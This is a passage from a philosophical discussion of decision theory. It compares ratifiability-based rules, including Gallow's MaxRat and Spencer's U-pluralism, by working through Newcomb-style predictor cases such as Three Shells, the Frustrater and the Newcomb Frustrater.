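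Spencer and Wells argue that the rule goes wrong by giving strict priority to ratifiable options, which amounts to treating ratifiability as infinitely valuable. In their version, shell A pays only $1, and the rule still requires choosing it.

Ralph Wedgwood's proposal does no better in Three Shells. He compares each option's value with the average value of all the options under the same dependency hypothesis, then takes a conditional expectation of the difference. A beats the average by 5 − 5/3, or about 3.33, if the predictor expected A. B and C each beat it by 9 − 19/3, or about 2.67, if the predictor expected them. So Wedgwood's rule also selects A, whatever credences the agent has about her choice.

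### MaxRat

Gallow, David Barnett and Abelard Podgorski have each defended a subtler rule, which Spencer calls MaxRat. It measures *how* ratifiable an option is. Write Uₓ(y) for the expected value of y on the credences that the agent has given that she chooses x. Then

R(x, y) = Uₓ(x) − Uₓ(y)

is the amount by which she will expect x to beat y if she chooses x. In a choice between two options, she should take x if R(x, y) is greater than R(y, x).

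In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow motivates the rule by distinguishing two kinds of news that an act can bring. An act may be evidence about what is already there, such as a million dollars in a box, and he thinks evidential decision theorists are wrong to count this in the act's favor. An act may also be evidence about how much good it will do compared with the alternative, and he thinks causal decision theorists are wrong to ignore that.

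In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes beats taking one by $1,000 whichever the agent chooses, so under MaxRat she should take both. MaxRat also gives the verdict Egan wanted in the Psychopath Button. On the earlier figures, R is −85 for pressing and −5 for refraining, so Paul should refrain.

With more than two options, the pairwise comparisons can run in a circle. On Spencer's figures for the Semi-Frustrater, they come out like this:

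| Comparison | Difference in R |
|---|---|
| Left hand, black beats right hand, white | 70 |
| Right hand, white beats left hand, white | 10 |
| Left hand, white beats right hand, black | 70 |
| Right hand, black beats left hand, black | 10 |

Gallow considers circular preferences irrational. He tells the agent to start with the largest differences and discard any comparison that would complete a circle. The two comparisons worth 70 survive, and only one of the two worth 10 can be added. Those two are equally strong, so he permits any option that ranks first under either way of breaking the tie, which here means the two left-handed options. (His own version reverses the hands and charges a small fee for using the better hand, but the reasoning is the same.) The rule thus permits dominated options, although dominance still always gives the agent some reason to prefer the dominating option.

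MaxRat's rankings don't depend on what the agent expects to do. In Three Shells it always favors B and C over A, because A would beat B by 5 if she chose A, while B would beat A by 9 if she chose B. Gallow welcomes this verdict and defends it for a version in which shell A holds a guaranteed $1. Spencer accepts it only when the agent isn't confident that she will pick A.

### Knowingly choosing the best

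Spencer made this point in a 2023 article, *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?* In the abstract on PhilPeople, he calls it a platitude that an agent may always knowingly choose her best option. He argues that MaxRat violates this platitude.

Suppose Amelia must choose between envelopes a and b. If her fairy godfather predicted that she would take a, he put $1 in a and nothing in b. If he predicted b, he put $2 in b and nothing in a. She is certain that he predicted correctly. MaxRat requires her to take b, since R(b, a) is 2 and R(a, b) is 1. But if she knows that she is going to take a, she can infer that a holds $1 and b is empty. MaxRat still forbids her to take a, although she knows that it is the better envelope.

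U permits her to take option a whenever her credence that she will take it is at least two-thirds. So does the two-option rule that follows from Spencer's theory, under which she should take an option if it has the higher U both on her present credences and given that she takes it.

Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, accepts that MaxRat violates the principle but replies that U and Spencer's rule violate it too. Casey also has two envelopes and a fairy godmother whose prediction he is certain is correct. If she predicted c, she put $1 in c and nothing in d. If she predicted d, she put $100 in d and nothing in c. Casey is 99% confident that he will take c, and in fact he will:

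U(c) = 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

U(d) = 0.01 × 100 = 1

Option d has the higher U for Casey. Spencer's rule also recommends d, because d would still have the higher U given that Casey took it. But if someone can know what he will do without being completely certain, Casey knows that he will take c, and therefore that c holds $1 and d holds nothing. If 99% confidence is too low for knowledge, Gallow can change the example by raising both Casey's confidence and the prize in d.

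One could deny that Casey knows what he will do, perhaps because so much money is at stake or because deliberation crowds out prediction. Gallow answers that a defender of MaxRat could say the same about Amelia. He also offers a counterexample to a principle in one of Spencer's footnotes, that nobody can know x to be better than y while y has the higher expected value. Suppose you know that Grant is six feet tall and are 99% sure that Emilia is five feet tall, with a 1% chance that a growth ray has made her 200 feet tall. Her expected height is 6.95 feet, which is greater than Grant's. But if you can know that the ray did not hit her, you can still know that Grant is taller. Similarly, it can be rational to buy insurance that you know you won't need.

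Gallow's reply shows that Spencer can't use the principle against MaxRat if he allows knowledge without certainty. Spencer could restate the principle for agents who are certain of what they will do. U would then satisfy it, because someone who is certain he will take the better option gives that option the higher U. Gallow points out that MaxRat might then give no verdict, since Amelia may have no credences conditional on an option she is certain she won't take. But that defense is awkward for anyone who thinks such credences exist.

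The principle also leaves out a difference between the two examples. Casey has an ordinary reason to take d, which is a small chance of a large prize. If Amelia is 99.9% confident that she will take a, then b offers her a 0.1% chance of $2 in place of a nearly certain $1. It is hard to see why she should take it. Gallow's best answer is that she doesn't have to treat her confidence as fixed. In his 2020 article, he argues that an agent can make a different choice likely just by forming the intention to make it, and that a theory should not forbid her to form that intention and act on it. If he is right, Amelia may take b, but it doesn't follow that she is forbidden to take a.

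Gallow adds that Spencer already rejects a slightly stronger principle, that it is permissible to choose whatever one knows to be best. Imogen's fairy godfather put $10 in j and nothing in i if he predicted i, and $2 in i and $1 in j if he predicted j. Spencer's theory tells her to take j. But if she knows that she will take j, she knows that i is better, so the stronger principle would permit her to take i. Gallow finds the two principles equally plausible. Spencer has a reason to separate them, though, because Imogen would lose her knowledge that i is better if she decided to take i, whereas Amelia would keep hers as she took a.

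### Why would this quantity matter?

Counterexamples can eliminate individual monist proposals, but Spencer points out that they can't eliminate all of them. Suppose there is always a fact about which options are permissible. Then we can define a quantity that is 1 for every permissible option and 0 for every other. In Three Shells it would be 0 for A and 1 for B and C when the agent thinks all three equally likely, and 1 for A and 0 for the others when she is 70% confident of picking A. In every problem, the options that maximize this quantity are exactly the rationally permissible ones. But the quantity doesn't explain why they are permissible, since an option has the value 1 only because it is permissible.

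So the dispute is about whether a monist can explain why her quantity matters if only value matters fundamentally. Spencer calls this the problem of consequentialist credentials.

Decision theorists usually try to solve it with a representation theorem. They lay down formal conditions on rational choice and prove that anyone who meets them chooses as if she were maximizing a certain quantity. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did this for expected utility, and Leonard Savage, Joyce and Buchak have proved similar theorems. But according to Spencer, the conditions in all the familiar theorems entail Alpha. If the proof from the Semi-Frustrater is sound, rational choice does not meet those conditions, so the theorems don't apply to it.

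Even a theorem with weaker conditions would show at best that an option is permissible if and only if it maximizes some quantity. A monist would need a further principle to show that the option is permissible because it maximizes that quantity. Such a theorem also need not favor monism. The published article credits a reviewer with suggesting that someone might prove a theorem in which agents act as if they maximize different quantities in different circumstances.

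Spencer thinks the prospects of explaining quantities like J are "very dim indeed", though he admits he can't prove it. It is hard to believe that rational people care about the arctangent of V, but the arctangent is only a device for writing Jeffrey's rule as one formula. The question is whether anything about value explains why ratifiable options should come first, and Three Shells suggests that nothing does.

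The argument has less force against Gallow, who offers an explanation in terms of value. On his account, an agent should care about how much good her act will do compared with the alternatives, and should ignore evidence that things were already good. A consequentialist can still ask why the difference in value between two options should matter in itself if only the resulting value matters. Gallow can answer that this difference is the part of the value that is up to the agent. Spencer gives no argument that rules this answer out.

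Spencer also argues against monism by considering people who, unlike the ideal agents discussed so far, can't always work out what follows from their beliefs. In a case called the Fire, a firefighter calculates the U of entering a burning building through each of three doors, then loses her notes. She remembers only that the middle door scored 9 and that one of the others scored 10 and the other 0. She has no time to recalculate, so she must take the middle door, even though she is certain that it does not maximize U.

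## Spencer's pluralist theory and the problems it faces

### The best quantity that can guide the agent

The firefighter who has lost her notes can't act on U, because she doesn't know which door maximizes it. But she can act on her expectation of each door's U, which is 9 for the middle door and 5 for each of the others. Generalizing from cases like hers, Spencer proposes that options are rationally permissible because they maximize the quantity that best serves the realization of value, among the quantities that can guide the agent on that occasion. The proposal is also his solution to the problem of consequentialist credentials. If only value matters fundamentally, a quantity matters because of the value that people can expect from maximizing it.

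To measure this, he gives each quantity Q a score in each decision problem d:

S(Q, d) = Σ C(w) @(Q, w, d)

The sum runs over possible worlds w. C(w) is the agent's present credence in w, and @(Q, w, d) is the average actual value, in w, of the options that maximize Q. The score is the actual value she now expects from an option that maximizes Q. In Boxes like Miners, actual value scores 10, because the box with the most money holds $10 in every world she thinks possible. The middle box maximizes U, so U scores 9. If a quantity ranked boxes by their best possible contents, both outer boxes would maximize it, and it would score 5.

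A quantity's overall score is its average score across all decision problems. Spencer doesn't know how to weight the problems, so he uses a comparison that needs no exact weights. One quantity outscores another if it never does worse and sometimes does better.

That is enough to ensure that no quantity whose maximizers depend only on the agent's credences and utilities scores higher than U. Such a quantity selects the same options in every world, so its score in a problem is the average U of those options, which can't exceed the highest U. A few quantities tie with U, such as one that always selects the leftmost of the options with the highest U. Spencer rules these out with a continuity condition, on which a tiny change in utility should not suddenly make an unselected option a maximizer. The "leftmost" quantity violates this condition because, when two options tie in U, the slightest improvement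 to the right-hand one makes it the sole maximizer of U and so the only option selected.

An evidential decision theorist will object that the formula favors U from the start, because it weights worlds by present credences rather than by credences conditional on the choice. In Newcomb's problem, the formula scores V $1,000 below U. Spencer replies that he has found no plausible scoring method that ranks V above U without sometimes ranking V above actual value.

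Arif Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells that a one-boxer could replace actual value, as the objective standard, with the value an agent would expect from an option if she knew every fact that her choice gives her no evidence about. Spencer and Wells answer with the Frustrater case. If box A in fact holds all $100, A is plainly the best option, but on Ahmed's suggestion the envelope is objectively best.

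### Why a guide has to be stable

If a quantity could guide an agent whenever it depended only on her credences and utilities, U would be the standard in every problem and Spencer would be a monist. He avoids this result with an account of reasons. The fact that an option a maximizes Q can be an agent's reason for choosing a just if two conditions hold:

1. She is in a position to know that a maximizes Q.
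2. On the supposition that she chooses a, she is still in a position to know that a maximizes Q.

An ideal agent always meets the first condition, which the firefighter fails. To meet the second, she needs an option a that maximizes Q both on her present credences and on Cᵃ, so Q can guide her only if some option stably maximizes it. U therefore guides her in all stable problems but no unstable ones.

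Spencer and Wells defend this by considering an agent who tries to follow U in an unstable problem. Either she does not know what she is about to do, in which case nothing is guiding her choice, or she expects to choose an option that does not maximize U.

Spencer and Wells think the same requirement applies even to actual value. In one of their cases, there are four boxes in a row, and the middle two hold $9 each. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take either of the two boxes on the left, he put $10 in the rightmost box. Otherwise he put it in the leftmost box. The agent expects to take the left-hand middle box, so she knows that the rightmost box has the $10. Spencer and Wells say she must still take one of the $9 boxes, because if she chose the rightmost box, she would no longer have grounds to think it held anything.

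This case won't persuade a defender of U, since U also favors the outer box. Someone who agrees with Armendt that the right evaluation changes with the agent's beliefs can say that a reason is good enough if it holds when the agent decides. Anyone who says this rejects the second condition, and with it Spencer's argument for ever using anything but U.

The account of guidance also lets Spencer and Wells argue for taking both boxes without condemning every dominated option. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what either option is worth, but she knows that taking both boxes has the higher actual value, and she would still know this if she took both. So actual value can guide her. In the Semi-Frustrater, she knows only that, for each box, using her right hand is better than using her left, and she doesn't know which of the four options is best.

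### From U to V in steps

To find a substitute when U can't guide, Spencer takes a dependency hypothesis to specify the laws of nature and the history of the world up to the moment of choice, as far as these are beyond the agent's control. He then makes the hypotheses less specific by deleting the latest slice of history, then the slice before it, and so on. When no history is left, he deletes the laws too. Each stage j yields a quantity:

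Uʲ(a) = Σ C(kʲ) V(akʲ)

Here the kʲ are the hypotheses remaining at stage j, and V(akʲ) is the utility the agent expects, supposing she chooses a and kʲ is true. Before any deletion, V(akʲ) is u(ak), so the first quantity is U. After the last deletion, only one empty hypothesis remains, and the quantity is V. The quantities in between hold earlier facts fixed, as U does, but let her choice count as evidence about later facts, as V does.

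Spencer calls his theory U-pluralism. As a procedure, it works like this:

1. Check whether any option stably maximizes U. If so, the permissible options are the ones that do.
2. If not, delete the latest slice of history and check the new quantity in the same way.
3. Carry on until some option stably maximizes the quantity. The options that do are permissible.

V doesn't depend on how confident the agent is that she will choose each option, so any option that maximizes V does so stably, and the procedure always ends.

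Spencer doesn't apply the procedure to Death in Damascus, but it is easy to do so. While the history still includes the entry in the appointment book, neither city is a stable choice. Once the entry is deleted, the hypotheses no longer specify which city is in the book. The man then has only the book's reliability to go on, which is the same for both cities, so each is worth 0.01 and he may go to either. This assumes that earlier history, such as the state of his brain, doesn't already determine the entry; if it does, the deletions have to go back further. In Khan's version, the cost of the journey breaks the tie, so the man must stay.

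In the Frustrater, the hypotheses at first specify what is in each box. One of the boxes then always beats the envelope, but neither box is a stable choice. Once the history no longer includes the prediction, each box is worth only its V, which was 7.5 on the earlier figures. The envelope is still worth 40 and is now a stable choice, so the agent must take it.

U-pluralism also requires taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, not pressing the Psychopath Button, and using the left hand in the Semi-Frustrater. In Three Shells, it requires shell A if the agent is confident enough that she will pick A, and otherwise permits only B and C.

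### Why not switch straight to V?

A simpler pluralist theory would use U in stable problems and V in unstable ones. It gives the same verdicts in all the cases discussed so far. Spencer rejects it because of a case he calls the Meta-Frustrater.

As in the Semi-Frustrater, the agent points to one of two boxes with either hand, and using her right hand earns her an extra $5. Two days ago the Meta-Frustrater, who is almost always correct, predicted which hand she would use. If he expected her right hand, he assigned her a minion who predicts her choice of box with 90% reliability. If he expected her left, he assigned her one who is 50% reliable. Each minion is equally reliable whichever hand she uses. Yesterday the assigned minion predicted which box she would choose and put $100 in the other.

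If the Meta-Frustrater is never wrong, every option has the same V as in the Semi-Frustrater. The simpler theory therefore selects the left hand, but Spencer thinks the agent must use her right. In the Semi-Frustrater, the predictor is bad at predicting left-handed choices, and the agent can exploit this. Here, neither minion is worse at predicting one hand than the other. By using her left hand, the agent gives up $5 just to get evidence that she is facing the weaker minion, which resembles taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Spencer admits that intuitions about such complicated cases are not always clear.

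U-pluralism gives the verdict he wants. While the history includes the minion's prediction, no option is stable. With yesterday deleted, the hypotheses still specify which minion she faces:

| | Facing the 90% minion | Facing the 50% minion |
|---|---|---|
| Right hand, either box | 15 | 55 |
| Left hand, either box | 10 | 50 |

The right hand is now worth $5 more under both hypotheses. Both right-handed options are stable, and the procedure stops before it reaches V.

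Bernhard Salow pointed out to Spencer that this depends on which prediction came first. Suppose both minions made their predictions two days ago, and the Meta-Frustrater chose between them yesterday. Deleting yesterday then removes the choice of minion but not the minions' predictions, and no option is stable. Once those predictions are deleted too, nothing in the hypotheses specifies the minion, and the left-handed options win.

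It is hard to see why the order should matter, since both events are in the past and beyond the agent's control. Spencer says his intuitions become less clear when the order changes. If the order makes no difference, he would keep U-pluralism but instead coarsen the hypotheses by first deleting the facts that are easiest to give up in counterfactual reasoning, whatever their dates. He suspects this method is better but finds it harder to work with, and he doesn't develop it.

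### Are these the right quantities?

Spencer needs two further claims to derive U-pluralism from his idea about guidance and value. One is that the quantities between U and V are ordered by score, so that each deletion of history lowers the score. The other is that the best available guide is always one of these quantities.

He supports the first with a computer simulation. Each run used 16 dependency hypotheses and four options, and distributed probabilities and utilities at random over the 64 combinations. With 16 hypotheses there are five quantities in the series. Spencer recorded the U of the option that maximized each one. After 15,000 runs, with U's average set to 1, the scores were as follows:

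| Quantity | Average score |
|---|---|
| U | 1 |
| U¹ | 0.9778 |
| U² | 0.9685 |
| U³ | 0.9651 |
| V | 0.9642 |

U's first place in the simulation isn't evidence for U, because the scores are averages of U and no other quantity could have beaten it. V's last place doesn't count against someone who thinks V is the right measure of an option's worth. Only the order of the lower four quantities is informative, and the last two differ by less than a tenth of one percent. The simulation also uses random credences, which rarely resemble those of someone facing a reliable predictor.

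Spencer calls the second claim speculative, and it faces a problem from a hybrid quantity that agrees with U in stable problems and with V in unstable ones. The hybrid never scores lower than V, and it scores higher in Newcomb's problem. It therefore outscores V by Spencer's test, so wherever both can guide the agent, V is not the best guide. Yet the hybrid is not in the series. A monist might welcome it, since it is a single quantity.

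The continuity condition excludes the hybrid because the hybrid's choices can jump when a tiny change in payoffs makes a stable problem unstable. But U-pluralism's verdicts jump at the same places. If an agent in Three Shells is 65% confident that she will pick A, adding 12 cents to A's $5 changes A from forbidden to required. Someone who accepts such jumps in what rationality permits can't easily object to them in a quantity.

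### Newcomb Frustrater

Spencer himself helped devise a counterexample to U-pluralism. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, published in *Analysis* in July 2024, he and Borchert construct it from two simpler problems.

In Newcomb Envelope, an agent can take an envelope holding at least $40 for free or pay $20 for it. A reliable predictor has added another $40 to the envelope if he expected her to pay. Paying has a V of 60 and taking it for free has a V of 40, but she does $20 better by taking it for free, whatever is in the envelope. The Doubled Frustrater is the Frustrater with $200 in the boxes instead of $100.

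Newcomb Frustrater combines Newcomb's problem with the Frustrater. The agent can take box A, take box B, take the envelope for free, or pay $20 for it. One predictor distributed $200 between the boxes to frustrate her. If he expected her to take the envelope, whether for free or for $20, he put $100 in each box. Another predictor added $40 to the envelope and to each box if he expected her to pay.

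| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted free envelope | Predicted paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $200 | $100 | $140 |
| Box B | $200 | $0 | $100 | $140 |
| Free envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Pay for envelope | $20 | $20 | $20 | $60 |

If the predictors are never wrong, V is 0 for each box, 40 for the free envelope and 60 for paying. The U of the free envelope is always 20 higher than that of paying, but at least one box always has a U at least 60 higher than that of the free envelope.

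Borchert and Spencer argue that anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater should take the free envelope here. Yet the free envelope doesn't maximize U, V, or any weighted average of the two. Paying scores higher than the free envelope if V gets more than half the weight, and one of the boxes does if V gets less than 60%.

Gallow's theory permits only the boxes, because they have the smaller expected shortfall. If the agent took a box, she would expect to have done $40 worse than with the free envelope. If she took the free envelope, she would expect to have done $60 worse than with a box. U-pluralism requires her to pay, because every quantity in the series that favors a box is unstable and the first stable one favors paying.

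The argument for the free envelope has three steps:

1. If an agent may take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, she may also decline to pay in Newcomb Envelope.
2. If she may choose the envelope in the Frustrater, she may also choose it in the Doubled Frustrater.
3. If she may have the free envelope in both of these simpler problems, she may also have it in Newcomb Frustrater.

Borchert and Spencer call the first step uncontroversial, but Gallow's theory conflicts with the second. In the original Frustrater, someone who takes the envelope expects to have missed only $10, so his theory selects the envelope. Doubling the money in the boxes raises this to $60 and reverses the verdict. Borchert and Spencer object that doubling the money makes the boxes no less frustrated. Gallow could reply that $60 is a lot more to miss than $10. But an agent who takes a box still expects to find it empty, however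 much money is in the other one.

U-pluralism conflicts with the third step. It selects the free envelope in each of the simpler problems but requires paying when they are combined. A defender might answer that combining problems can change what is permissible, especially since Spencer already holds that removing options can do so. But the agent would still be paying $20 for something she could have had for free, only because paying is good news. Spencer objected to using the left hand in the Meta-Frustrater because it gives up a sure gain for the sake of good news.

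The defense is harder to maintain for a variant in which one predictor fills the envelope and another fills the boxes. The first puts $80 in the envelope if he expects her to pay and $40 otherwise. The second divides the money between the boxes according to his own prediction, in the same amounts as before. The values of U and V are all unchanged, so neither causal nor evidential decision theory distinguishes this problem from the original. But U-pluralism now selects the free envelope.

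Borchert and Spencer don't state the timing, but the difference makes sense if the first predictor in each version also acted earlier. In the variant, deleting the later prediction leaves the envelope's contents settled and the boxes' contents open. Taking the free envelope is then worth $20 more than paying and is a stable choice. In the original, the prediction about the boxes comes first, so any history that settles the envelope's contents also settles too much about the boxes for any option to be stable.

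This is the sensitivity to order that Salow noticed. Spencer's alternative way of coarsening the hypotheses might remove it, but to select the free envelope in both versions, it would have to drop the contents of the boxes before those of the envelope, even though the agent has no more control over one than the other.

None of this is a problem for a committed one-boxer, who can simply pay, or for a causal decision theorist who is content to take a box. Solomon's 2025 proposal that causal decision theorists allow for risk aversion was developed for the Frustrater, but it extends to these cases and gives a different result again. A risk-averse causal decision theorist never pays for the envelope, since taking it for free is better whatever the predictions were, and she may well prefer the free envelope to the boxes because it is safe. But the second step is as awkward for her as it is for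 Gallow. With a Frustrater who is right 90% of the time, an exponent of 5 in her risk function is enough to make the envelope a stable choice in the original problem, but in the Doubled Frustrater the exponent has to be about 18.
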